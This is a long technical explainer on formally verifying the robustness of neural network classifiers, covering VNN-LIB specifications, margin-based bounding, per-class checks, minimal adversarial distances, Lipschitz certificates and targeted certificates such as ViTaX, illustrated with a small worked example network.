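(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
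```

Numbering starts at zero, so Y[0] is the logit of A. The first two lines describe the square of inputs, and the last line lists the two ways to fail. With K classes, the "or" has K − 1 entries.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) criticises the format because the user has to negate the property by hand. This is easy to get wrong. With "and" in place of "or", the last line would describe an input at which B and C both score at least as high as A, and a verifier could correctly report that none exists even though the network predicts B somewhere in the square. The files are also long. The paper's file for images with 792 input values and ten classes takes a couple of thousand lines to express one line of mathematics.

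Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and different solvers accepted incompatible variants, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). The new version has a formal grammar and defines precisely what every query means. A verifier can still mishandle the "or" that joins the classes in a query. Troxell and colleagues found one that returned only the verdict for the last class in the list, so a proof for that class could hide a failure against an earlier one.

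### Comparing ranges or bounding margins

A verifier can test in two ways whether a wrong class's logit can reach the original class's logit. In the range test, it bounds each logit separately and checks that the lower bound for the original class is above the upper bound for the other class. In the margin test, it bounds the difference between the two logits directly.

The margin test needs no extra layer, because the last layer of a classifier is linear. If W_y and W_j are the rows of weights for the original class and class j, b_y and b_j are their biases, and r is the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer, then

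m_j = (W_y − W_j)·r + (b_y − b_j)

The verifier replaces the last layer with this single row and bounds its output. In the example network, the rows for A and B are (1, 1) and (0, 2), so their difference is (1, −1), which gives r1 − r2. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) calls this step eliding the last layer. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats the output conditions as a matrix that forms an additional last layer, so the program can bound them all together.

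The range test can never do better than the margin test if both use the same set of possible outputs. At any point in that set, the original logit is at least its minimum and the other logit is at most its maximum, so

minimum of (A − B) ≥ minimum of A − maximum of B

The two sides are equal only if A reaches its minimum and B its maximum at the same point. The inequality holds for the exact reachable set as well as for any enclosure, so computing the ranges exactly doesn't remove the problem.

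At ε = 0.2, both ReLUs in the example network are stable. With x1 = 1 + 0.2·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.2·e2, the exact formulas are:

- A = 2 + 0.4·e1, with range [1.6, 2.4]
- B = 1 + 0.4·e1 − 0.4·e2, with range [0.2, 1.8]
- A − B = 1 + 0.4·e2, with range [0.6, 1.4]

The ranges of A and B overlap between 1.6 and 1.8, so the range test fails. But A equals 1.6 only when x1 is 0.8, and B equals 1.8 only when x1 is 1.2. Both logits rise with x1 at the same rate, and only subtracting one logit from the other cancels that shared change.

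| Wrong class | Exact range of its logit | Lowest A minus highest wrong logit | Interval bound on the margin | True minimum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | [0.2, 1.8] | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | [0.9, 1.7] | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fourth column certifies the prediction even though it uses the crudest enclosure, a box around the two hidden neurons. Exact logit ranges fail to certify it, so the choice of what to bound matters more here than the precision of the bounds.

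The permitted set of logits, where A is above B and above C, has slanted sides, so even a tight box around the reachable set can cross them when the reachable set does not. If the coordinates are the margins instead of the logits, the permitted set is the region where every coordinate is positive, and a tight box lies inside that region whenever the reachable set does. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) likewise notes that the tightest box around the logit differences is enough for an exact answer, but the tightest box around the logits is not.

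The difference also affects training. Gowal and colleagues train networks to withstand worst-case logits, where the original class has its lowest value and every other class has its highest. With the exact ranges above, these logits would be (1.6, 1.8, 1.7), which predict B, although no input in the square is classified as B. Eliding the last layer makes the worst case less pessimistic. Later work such as *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) assumes that the subtraction is part of the last layer.

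The range test can still rule out classes with much lower scores. At ε = 0.1, for example, A is at least 1.8, while B is at most 1.4 and C at most 1.5, so comparing ranges is enough to rule out both.

### What the classes share

Checking nine wrong classes takes much less than nine times the work of checking one, because the hidden layers and the ranges of their neurons are the same for every class. The verifier can also reuse the zonotope or star set for the last hidden layer to bound every margin. Each additional class then needs only one more weighted sum of the generators for a zonotope, or one more linear program for an approximate star.

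The same is true of linear bound propagation with fixed slopes. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents one such method, Fast-Lin. It stores the formula for each output as one row of a matrix and substitutes backwards for all rows at once. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons needs up to 3,000 such rows to find the ranges of its hidden neurons, and nine margins add nine more.

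Sharing becomes harder once the verifier optimises the slopes, because different margins may need different ones. The earlier example, ReLU(h) − 0.5·h on [−1, 1], needs a lower line of slope 0.5. If another margin contains ReLU(h) alone, it needs a slope of 0, so no single slope gives the correct minimum for both.

Separate slopes for each class avoid this loss but take up GPU memory. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation for a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists a default limit of 32 classes per batch when optimising slopes. A network with 100 classes therefore needs four batches for its 99 margins. Users who run out of memory can share some of the slopes, which loosens the bounds.

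### Easy classes and hard ones

The simplest way to save time is to stop working on a class as soon as its margin is proved. Before it starts optimising slopes, α,β-CROWN can drop the classes whose margins plain CROWN has already proved, although this option is off by default in the MATLAB interface. Wan and colleagues dismiss classes with the range test and sort the rest by the upper bounds on their logits, so that the verifier first checks the class most likely to yield a counterexample. If it finds one, it can skip the other classes. Adding this procedure to three existing verifiers made them up to 36 times faster.

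Wan and colleagues point out that the right order for checking the classes depends on ε, so sorting by the logits at the original input, though simpler, can give the wrong order. In the example, C is the runner-up at (1, 0.5), where the margin over C is 0.70 and the margin over B is 1.0. At ε = 0.45, however, the minimum margin over C is 0.25, while the minimum over B is 0.10. Sorting by the upper bounds on the logits puts B first, with 2.8 against 2.2 for C.

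Checking the classes in a good order helps most when the network is not robust. If the network is robust, the verifier has to prove every margin in any order, and the hardest one can take nearly all the time. At ε = 0.45, interval bounds alone prove the margin over C, but branch and bound has to split a neuron to prove the margin over B. In a large network, a hard margin may require millions of subproblems, and the splits that help prove one margin may do little for another.

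Batching can also delay the easy classes. MathWorks describes a stopping rule that ends slope optimisation for an input only when the smallest bound among all its conditions passes the threshold. If 98 of 99 margins are far above zero and one is just below, the optimisation continues. If time then runs out, the verdict for the whole input is "unknown", however many classes the verifier has ruled out.

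Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the annual competition's tests for CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, with 200, leave out images that plain CROWN can verify. Every remaining image therefore has at least one wrong class that CROWN cannot rule out. A verifier has 100 seconds to decide each image.

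### Separate checks or one search

A verifier that checks each class separately refutes the whole property if it refutes at least one class, and proves the property only if it proves every class. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". The procedure of Wan and colleagues continues after an undecided class, since a later class may still produce a counterexample.

A verifier can instead search for an input at which any of the wrong classes scores at least as high as the correct one. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) shows how to add units that compute the smallest of several margins, so that the whole property depends on the sign of one output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an equivalent construction with a linear layer followed by a maximum. Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, likewise combines all the subproblems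 into one model.

With exact computation, both approaches give the same answer. With relaxations they may not, because the minimum is itself a nonlinear operation. For two classes,

min(m_B, m_C) = m_C − ReLU(m_C − m_B)

At ε = 0.2, the input of this extra ReLU lies in [−0.7, 0.1], so it is unstable even though both of the network's own ReLUs are stable. Its upper line gives a lower bound of 0.425 on the smallest margin, while bounding the margins separately gives the exact value, 0.5. The loss is harmless here, but a network with 100 classes needs a minimum over 99 margins. In return, one search can use each split for every class at once.

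Attacks are well suited to checking all classes at once, because a counterexample against any class is enough to refute robustness. By default, the MATLAB interface runs an attack before it computes bounds. In an example from its documentation, the program tests 20 images of digits using CROWN without branch and bound. It refutes robustness for 13 images, proves it for 4 and leaves 3 undecided. The 13 refuted images don't require bounds on all nine margins.

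### When the conditions must hold together

Robustness can be split into separate checks because a counterexample has to satisfy only one condition in a list. For some other properties, a counterexample must satisfy several conditions at the same input. Checking the conditions in such a conjunction one by one can leave a true property unproved.

The competition's YOLO benchmark is an example. YOLO networks find objects in images and draw boxes around them. The benchmark's small version divides an image into 13 × 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in total. The property holds if at least one box still predicts the original object with confidence above a set threshold, however the image changes within the permitted region. A counterexample is an image on which every box fails.

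It would be enough to prove that one particular box always keeps the object, but the property does not require this. One box may keep it in some versions of the image and a neighbouring box in the others. Suppose there are only two relevant boxes, and their confidences exceed the threshold by

s1 = 0.1 + x and s2 = 0.1 − x, for x in [−0.5, 0.5]

s1 and s2 each fall to −0.4 somewhere, so checking them separately proves nothing. But the two boxes never fail together, because s1 + s2 is always 0.2, so at least one of them is positive. A verifier can look for such a combination by giving each condition a nonnegative weight and bounding the weighted sum. It can also split the region at x = 0, since the first box keeps the object for x ≥ 0 and the second keeps it for x ≤ 0.

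The competition's specifications can combine both forms, as a list of alternatives that each contain several joint conditions. A verifier may check the alternatives one at a time, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) suggests, but it has to check the conditions within each alternative together. Rewriting a property in this form can make it much longer. If ten boxes could each fail in two ways, through low confidence or a wrong object prediction, listing every way for all ten to fail would take 2^10 = 1,024 entries.

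## How far is an input from the nearest decision boundary?

The distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary, called the minimal adversarial distance, is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the network's prediction. A certificate at a fixed ε shows that this distance is greater than ε, but not by how much. Computing the distance exactly is hard, so researchers usually bound it from below with a verifier and from above with an attack.

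### One distance per wrong class

Let m_j(x) again be the margin of the original class over class j. The distance to the pairwise boundary with class j, where the two logits are equal, is

d_j(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which m_j(x + δ) ≤ 0

and the minimal adversarial distance is the smallest of these:

d(x) = minimum of d_j(x) over all wrong classes j

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Estimation Error*, prove this formula in two steps. If a change δ alters the prediction, some class j has caught up with the original class at x + δ, so δ is at least as large as d_j(x). Conversely, at any point where a class j has caught up, the original class is no longer strictly ahead, so d(x) cannot exceed d_j(x). (A tie counts as a change here, as it does in the specifications that verifiers read.)

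In the example network at (1, 0.5), the margin over B is 2·x2 as long as both ReLUs are active. It reaches zero at x2 = 0, so the L∞ distance to the boundary with B is 0.5. The margin over C is 0.5·(x1 + x2) − 0.05, which reaches zero when x1 + x2 = 0.1. The L∞ distance to that boundary is 0.7, with both inputs falling by that amount. The minimal adversarial distance is therefore 0.5.

The nearest tie between A and C is at (0.3, −0.2), where both have a logit of 0.6. But B has a logit of 1.0 there, so the network predicts B, and this tie isn't on the boundary of the region where it predicts A. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, prove that including such ties never changes the minimum distance. If a third class had a higher logit than the original class at the nearest tie of any kind, it would have tied with the original class earlier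 on the straight line from x, at a nearer point. The formula therefore gives the right overall distance, although d_C is not the distance to an input that the network classifies as C.

### A lower bound by bisection

A verifier that answers questions about a fixed ε can also find a radius. Weng and colleagues do this with Fast-Lin. Its bounds depend on ε in a complicated way, because the range of every hidden neuron does, so there is no formula for the largest ε that works. Fast-Lin uses bisection instead:

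1. Start with an ε that the verifier can prove, such as 0, and one that it cannot.
2. Test the value halfway between them.
3. If the proof succeeds, this value replaces the lower end. Otherwise it replaces the upper end.
4. Repeat until the two ends are close enough, and return the lower one.

Ten steps shrink the search interval by a factor of about a thousand. Weng and colleagues run the search for each wrong class and take the smallest result as the certified radius of the prediction. A user who needs only that radius can run a single search that tests all the margins at each ε.

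For the example network, the zonotope's lower bound on the margin of A over B is 1.25 − 3ε once ε exceeds 0.25. A search between 0 and 1 begins as follows:

- ε = 0.5 gives −0.25, so the verdict is "unknown".
- ε = 0.25 gives 0.5, a proof.
- ε = 0.375 gives 0.125, a proof.
- ε = 0.4375 gives −0.06, so the verdict is "unknown".

The search converges to 0.417. Failures such as the one at 0.4375 limit the search but are not upper bounds on the distance, because no counterexample exists below ε = 0.5.

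The same search with other bounds gives very different radii. The table shows the formula for each lower bound near the ε at which that bound reaches zero.

| What the verifier bounds | Lower bound on A − B | Radius against B | Lower bound on A − C | Radius against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each logit, with intervals | 1 − 8ε | 0.125 | 0.7 − 7ε | 0.1 |
| Each logit, with exact ranges | 1 − 6ε | 0.167 | 0.7 − 4ε | 0.175 |
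| The margin, with intervals | 1 − 4ε | 0.25 | 0.7 − ε | 0.7 |
| The margin, with a zonotope | 1.25 − 3ε | 0.417 | 0.7 − ε | 0.7 |
| The margin, exactly | 1 − 2ε | 0.5 | 0.7 − ε | 0.7 |

C has the second-highest logit, but the decision boundary with B is closer to the input because the worst-case margin over B falls by 2 per unit of ε, while the worst-case margin over C falls by only 1. From ε = 0.3 onwards, B has the smaller worst-case margin.

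Loose bounds can also reverse the apparent order of the boundaries. Interval bounds on the logits certify a radius of 0.125 against B but only 0.1 against C, so C looks nearer. The error is much larger for C, whose true distance is seven times the certified radius. Per-class certified radii therefore do not reliably rank the true distances.

On average, though, the runner-up tends to have the smallest certified radius. Weng and colleagues computed Fast-Lin radii against three target classes for images of digits. On a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average was 0.018 for the runner-up, 0.022 for a random wrong class and 0.024 for the class with the lowest score. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, raised these averages about eightfold, to 0.147, 0.173 and 0.201. The differences between classes are small by comparison, and individual inputs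 can still behave like the example.

### Verdicts that are not monotone in ε

If a prediction is stable within some ε, it is stable within every smaller ε. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and can prove stability for one ε can also prove it for every smaller ε, because narrowing the input ranges never widens the output ranges. But a proof with zonotopes or linear bounds may succeed for one ε and fail for a smaller one, because the slopes of the bounding lines also change with ε.

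A single ReLU is enough to show this. Suppose the margin is

m(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.75·x + 0.02

and the original input is x = 1. The margin is never below 0.02, so the prediction is stable at every ε. When ε is greater than 1, the ReLU is unstable and the zonotope's lower line has slope λ = (1 + ε)/(2ε).

- At ε = 1.5, x lies in [−0.5, 2.5] and λ is 0.833. The lower bound is (0.833 − 0.75) × (−0.5) + 0.02 = −0.02, and the verdict is "unknown".
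- At ε = 2, x lies in [−1, 3] and λ is exactly 0.75. The terms in x cancel, the lower bound is 0.02, and the proof succeeds.

The zonotope verifier proves the property for ε up to about 1.10, fails between 1.10 and 1.82, and succeeds again up to about 2.05. A bisection that starts between 0 and 3 first tests 1.5, where the proof fails, and ends up at 1.10. This result is sound because the verifier proved the property at that radius, but it is only about half of the largest radius the verifier can prove. DeepPoly and CROWN, which switch a neuron's lower slope between 0 and 1 as its range changes, can behave similarly in deeper layers. A complete verifier avoids the problem only if it has enough time to decide every case.

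Testing a few larger radii after the search ends is a remedy that takes little compute. Any success raises the certified radius, since a proof at one radius covers all the smaller ones.

### An upper bound from attacks

The distance from an input to any point with a different prediction is an upper bound on its distance to the nearest decision boundary. In the example network, the point (1, −0.01) has logits A = 2.0 and B = 2.02, so the network predicts B there and the boundary is at most 0.51 away. The zonotope's radius gives a lower bound of 0.417, so the distance is between 0.417 and 0.51.

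A minimum-norm attack looks for the nearest such point, whereas most attacks look for any counterexample within a fixed ε. The natural starting point is a linear estimate of the distance, the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. In the example, this gives 1.0/2 = 0.5 for B and 0.70/1 = 0.7 for C. Both are exact because the margins are linear all the way to the boundary. In a larger network, the gradient changes along the way, so the attack has to search.

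*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search, APGD-min. It starts with the linear estimate as its radius and looks for a misclassified input within that radius. If it finds one, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest distance found so far, and otherwise it expands the radius. The attack can also target particular classes to guide the search, but a change to any wrong class counts as a success.

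Brau and colleagues' 2022 method searches along a single line in the direction of the gradient. The margin may cross zero more than once along this line, so ordinary bisection can find a later crossing instead of the first. The distance to that crossing is still an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary, but a looser one than necessary.

No attack shows how close its result is to the true minimum distance, so Scionis and colleagues compare attacks with one another. They ran a large pool of attacks on 30 networks trained to resist them and recorded the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. They then built smaller ensembles that come close to these distances with a limited number of queries (each forward or backward pass through the network counts as one). Their index measures how closely an ensemble matches the full pool over all values of ε, with 100% for a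 perfect match. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensembles averaged 98.9% under L1 and 99.6% under both L2 and L∞ on 13 networks that were not used to choose the ensembles.

These percentages measure closeness to the best known attack, not to the true distance, and better attacks can still be found. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for benchmarks, left one ImageNet classifier with 20.3% accuracy at an L2 distance of 3. The new ensemble reduced this to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had missed a decision boundary within that distance for about one image in twenty. Under L∞, the most studied norm, AutoAttack was ahead by only 0.2 percentage points on average. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so a network whose gradients are uninformative could look more robust than it is.

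### How wide is the gap?

Weng and colleagues compare certified, exact and attack distances on the same networks, which is rarely done. The table shows L∞ distances averaged over 100 images, each measured toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The exact distances come from Reluplex, which could handle only the two smallest networks.

| Network | Certified by Fast-Lin | Exact | Found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
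| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 0.031 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 neurons | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.031 | Not feasible | 0.129 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.0082 | Not feasible | 0.130 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.0009 | Not feasible | 0.019 |

On the two small networks, the attack overestimated the distance by 4% and 19%, while the certified radius was too small by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Most of the gap between the two estimates therefore came from the certificate. On the larger networks, the attack distance is 4 to 21 times the certified radius. The true distances are unknown, but the results on the small networks suggest that they are closer to the attack distances.

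These numbers date from 2018, and both verification and attacks have improved since. Recent verification work mostly reports certified accuracy at a fixed ε, which counts the inputs whose distance provably exceeds ε. A successful attack proves that an input's distance is smaller than ε. In Zhou and colleagues' 2025 results, described earlier, these two methods leave almost no inputs undecided on an MNIST network, but they leave a substantial share undecided on the largest CIFAR-10 network.

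Testing at a single ε also hides how the distances are distributed. Scionis and colleagues plot the share of images each network still classifies correctly as ε grows, and the networks' curves often cross. When they used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of L2 distances, 17 networks moved by at least five places as the distance changed.

### Exact distances

For a ReLU network and the L1 or L∞ distance, one can write the search for the nearest boundary as a mixed-integer linear program, as Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, explain. The usual encoding gives each unstable ReLU a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. With l and u as the bounds on the ReLU's input h, its output r satisfies

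r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ u·z and r ≤ h − l·(1 − z)

When z is 1, these constraints force r = h, and when z is 0 they force r = 0. The solver minimises ε subject to the wrong class scoring at least as high as the original one. In the example, the case with both ReLUs active gives ε = 0.5 for class B, and every other combination needs at least 0.75. A large network has far too many combinations for this method, and smooth activations don't have separate active and inactive cases.

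Even approximating this distance is hard in the worst case. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n of the true L1 distance for every ReLU network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

The proof uses the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element of a list. In the simplest version of the proof, the network has one input per set, which is 1 if the set is chosen and 0 if not. Each element has a hidden unit that outputs 1 if at least one chosen set contains it. The network's output is positive only when all these units output 1. If no sets are chosen at first, the smallest change that makes the output positive is to choose the sets in a smallest cover, so the L1 distance is the number of sets in that cover. Earlier work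 had shown that this number is hard to approximate. An extra layer of neurons extends the argument to inputs that can take any real value.

Exact distances are also possible for polynomial networks, whose activation functions are powers such as h². Each pairwise boundary is then the solution set of a polynomial equation. At the nearest boundary point, the line back to the original input x0 must be perpendicular to the boundary, which gives the equations

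x − x0 + λ·∇(f_j − f_y)(x) = 0 and f_j(x) = f_y(x)

where f_y and f_j are the logits of the original class and class j, and λ is an unknown multiplier. With n inputs, this is a system of n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns.

For example, suppose the margin is x2 − x1² and the input is (0, 1). The boundary is a parabola, and three of its points satisfy the equations: (0, 0), at distance 1, and (±0.71, 0.5), at distance 0.87. A local search that stopped at (0, 0) would report the wrong distance. Alexandr and colleagues avoid this by computing every solution. They use homotopy continuation, which starts from a simple system whose solutions are known, gradually deforms it into the one to be solved, and tracks each solution as it changes. They then discard the non-real solutions and take the nearest real one, repeating this for each wrong class.

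The number of complex solutions for a typical input is called the Euclidean distance degree, and it measures how hard the problem is for a given architecture. It is 1 for a straight line and 3 for a parabola. The general upper bound on this degree grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the approach gives exact answers and theoretical insight for small polynomial models but does not replace ReLU verifiers.

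### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

A much cheaper lower bound needs no set propagation. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the logits have a known constant L in the Lp norm, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

(margin over the runner-up) / (2^(1/q)·L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. The factor 2^(1/q) allows for one logit falling while the other rises. It is √2 for the Euclidean distance and 2 for L∞.

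The simplest way to get L is to multiply the layers' constants. In the example network under L∞, each of the two weight matrices has a constant of 2 and ReLU has a constant of 1, so the product is 4. The certified radius is 0.70/(2 × 4) = 0.0875, less than a fifth of the true distance.

Entesari and colleagues give a version with a separate constant L_j for each margin:

radius = minimum of m_j(x)/L_j over all wrong classes j

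In the example, the best constants are 2 for the margin over B and 1 for the margin over C. The radius is the smaller of 1.0/2 and 0.70/1, which is 0.5. This radius is exact because the margin over B falls at its maximum rate all the way to the boundary. In a trained network, the rate usually varies, and finding the best constant is hard.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound that loosens rapidly with depth. On Weng and colleagues' MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, this method certified an average L∞ radius of 0.0026 with two layers and 0.00007 with three, while Fast-Lin certified 0.031 and 0.022.

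For smooth networks, Entesari and colleagues improve the bound by using the gradient at the input together with a limit K on how fast the gradient can change. If the gradient has size g and the margin is m, the margin stays positive as long as

g·ε + K·ε²/2 < m

The same information gives an upper bound, because a step down the gradient must reach the boundary by the length ε at which g·ε − K·ε²/2 equals m. With m = 1, g = 2 and K = 1, the distance lies between 0.449 and 0.586. The upper bound exists only if g² is at least 2·K·m, and both bounds get looser as K increases.

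### Networks whose output is the distance

One can build a network from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1 instead of estimating L after training. Computing a certified radius then takes a single forward pass. This radius is usually smaller than the true distance to the boundary, because the margin may change more slowly than the maximum rate along the way. The two would be equal if the margin changed at the maximum rate everywhere.

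Brau, Rossolini and colleagues try to build such a network, called a signed distance classifier, in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*. For every pair of classes, the difference between the two logits has a gradient of Euclidean length 1 almost everywhere. The hidden layers use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of the gradient, and activations such as the absolute value, whose slope is always 1 or −1. In the last layer, the difference between any two rows of weights has length 1.

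The word "almost" is necessary because the only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 at every point are linear, and a linear classifier would be too weak for images. The network therefore has kinks, and its margin only approximates the distance to the nearest decision boundary.

The test compared each network's certificate with the distance that a minimum-norm attack found on CIFAR-10. For three ordinary networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, the certificate averaged 26% to 58% of the attack distance. For the new networks, it averaged 96% with normalised inputs and 70 to 71% with raw pixels. The raw-pixel attacks had to produce valid images, which can increase the attack distance and lower the ratio. Since an attack can only overestimate the distance to the boundary, the certificates may be a larger share of the true distance than these percentages.

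The tighter certificate comes with some loss of accuracy. With normalised inputs, the best new network classified 72.7% of the images correctly, compared with 79.0% for the best of the others. Enlarging the images from 32 to 256 pixels per side raised the 72.7% to 76.8%, and to 78.5% with raw pixels. In an ideal signed distance classifier, the class with the second-highest logit always has the nearest boundary, so the reversal between B and C in the example network could not occur.

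### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary?

The minimal distance describes only the nearest boundary point. If this distance is small, the boundary could be close in one unusual direction and far away in all others, or it could be close in many directions.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the smallest Euclidean change that alters the prediction, then repeatedly for the smallest such change perpendicular to all those already found. They stopped at 50 directions, a limit the search reached for every image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so there may be many more such directions.

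The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a change of length 0.25 altered the prediction for about 98% of images along the first direction and 89% along the tenth. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images. A change of length 1 then altered the prediction for about 60% of images along the first direction and 19% along the tenth, and a change of length 2 altered it for 97% and 81%, respectively.

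Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the ones they had found, and the boundary was usually not much farther away in those directions. They excluded boundary points that would need impossible pixel values, which in some cases removed more than half of the sampled directions. All the distances come from searches, so they are upper bounds, and the boundary may be closer.

These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on narrow spikes of the boundary. They also suggest that protecting a network in the one direction where the boundary is closest would extend its certified radius only slightly, because the boundary is almost as close in other directions.

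The number of nearby directions depends on the data. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of the images, partly because most pixels are close to black or white and the boundary often lies outside the permitted range. Training also affects which classes are nearby. On the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the variety of wrong classes around the images for eight of the ten original classes, all except birds and ships. On a larger network, it did so for six of the ten.

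## What changes when only certain wrong classes matter?

An all-class certificate cannot extend past the nearest decision boundary, whichever class lies behind it. That limit is wrong for some uses. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network that reads traffic signs. For their picture of a stop sign, the nearest boundary is with "no passing", an error they rate as low risk. They are more worried about "60 kph", which lies further away. The all-class certificate stops at the "no passing" boundary, so it does not show how far the picture is from "60 kph".

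A targeted certificate is a proof that one named class cannot overtake the original class within the input region. Wan and colleagues called this property "j-robust" in 2020. Existing verifiers can produce such a proof because they already bound one margin per wrong class and can bound fewer of them. In the VNN-LIB file for the example network, the last line would become `(assert (>= Y[2] Y[0]))`, which describes only the inputs where C scores at least as high as A. Understanding what the proof allows a user to conclude is harder than producing it.

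### Three distances

For the example network at (1, 0.5), the question "how far away is C?" has more than one answer.

| Event | L∞ distance | An input at that distance | Logits there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction first changes (to B) | 0.5 | (1, 0) | A = 2, B = 2, C = 1.55 |
| C first draws level with A | 0.7 | (0.3, −0.2) | A = 0.6, B = 1.0, C = 0.6 |
| The network first predicts C | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | A = B = C = 0.2 |

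The last distance has a short proof. C scores at least as high as A only if r1 is at most 0.1, and at least as high as B only if r2 is at most 0.5·r1 + 0.05. If both conditions hold, r2 is also at most 0.1. A ReLU never outputs less than its input, so (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2), which equals 2·x1, is at most r1 + r2 and therefore at most 0.2. Hence x1 is at most 0.1, which is at least 0.9 below its original value.

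At ε = 0.6, the targeted certificate against C holds, since A's margin over C is at least 0.1 throughout the square. But the square also contains (1, −0.1), where the logits are A = 2.0, B = 2.2 and C = 1.6, so the network predicts B. A targeted certificate therefore rules out a change to the targeted class, but not to other classes.

The targeted certificate can also fail when the network never predicts the wrong class that matters. At ε = 0.8, the square contains (0.2, −0.3), where C has a logit of 0.55 and A only 0.5, so no verifier can prove that A outscores C throughout the square. But B has a logit of 1.0 at that point, and the network doesn't predict C anywhere in the square. To prove this, a verifier has to search for inputs at which C scores at least as high as both A and B, a joint condition of the kind that the YOLO benchmark also needs. If the only worry is that the network will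 output "60 kph", proving this weaker property is enough, and the targeted certificate is stricter than necessary.

The three distances always come in this order. The nearest boundary is at most as far away as any pairwise one. An input that the network classifies as C must score at least as high for C as for A, so it is at least as far away as the boundary between A and C.

### How ViTaX selects features

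Wang and colleagues' system ViTaX combines a targeted certificate with a choice of features. They present the result as an explanation of the form "even if these pixels change, the network will not take this sign for that one", which philosophers and psychologists call a semifactual. Let y be the original class, t the target class and S a set of features. Each feature in S may change by up to ε, and all other features keep their original values. The network is targeted ε-robust for S if

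lowest logit of y > highest logit of t

where each side is taken over all these changed inputs. ViTaX looks for S as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the target's logit with respect to each feature, and rank the features by its absolute value, largest first.
2. Let the first u features in the ranking vary, and use star sets to bound the logits.
3. If the condition holds, try a longer prefix of the ranking. If it fails, try a shorter one.
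4. Return the longest prefix that passed.

In Wang and colleagues' example with 16 features, the condition fails for the first 16 and the first 8, holds for the first 4, fails for the first 6 and holds for the first 5, so ViTaX returns the first 5. Each test halves the remaining range, so an image of 784 pixels needs about ten solver calls. Bisection is valid because freeing more features can only enlarge the reachable set, so the lowest logit of y can only fall and the highest logit of t can only rise. Once the condition fails for one prefix, it therefore fails for every longer prefix.

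The selected pixels often make visual sense. For a "straight ahead" sign, they lie beside the shaft of the arrow, on the side where a "turn left" or "turn right" sign would have its arrowhead. The size of the set also depends on the target. For pictures of a 4, Wang and colleagues could free an average of 9.6% of the pixels when the target was 9, and between 14.9% and 17.7% for each other digit. A 4 is easy to turn into a 9, so fewer sensitive pixels can vary before the proof fails.

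### The comparison with VeriX

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues mainly compare their method with VeriX (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022). VeriX explains a prediction with a set of features. If these stay fixed, no change of up to ε in the remaining features can alter the prediction to any other class. VeriX goes through the features from least to most sensitive, freeing one more each time and calling a verifier to check that the prediction still cannot change. If the verifier proves this, the feature stays free. Otherwise the feature joins the explanation, and any counterexample the verifier found shows how that feature can help to change the prediction.

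The experiments used 100 correctly classified test images, a small fully connected network for MNIST and a small convolutional network for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The main quality measure was fidelity:

fidelity = (rise in the target's logit − penalty) / original logit of y

ViTaX's solver finds the worst-case change of the selected features towards the target class, and the rise is the effect of that change. The penalty is the sum of the amounts by which any third classes end above the target. A separate stability test replaced the features outside the explanation with features from images of the target class, 500 times per image, and counted how often the prediction did not change to the target.

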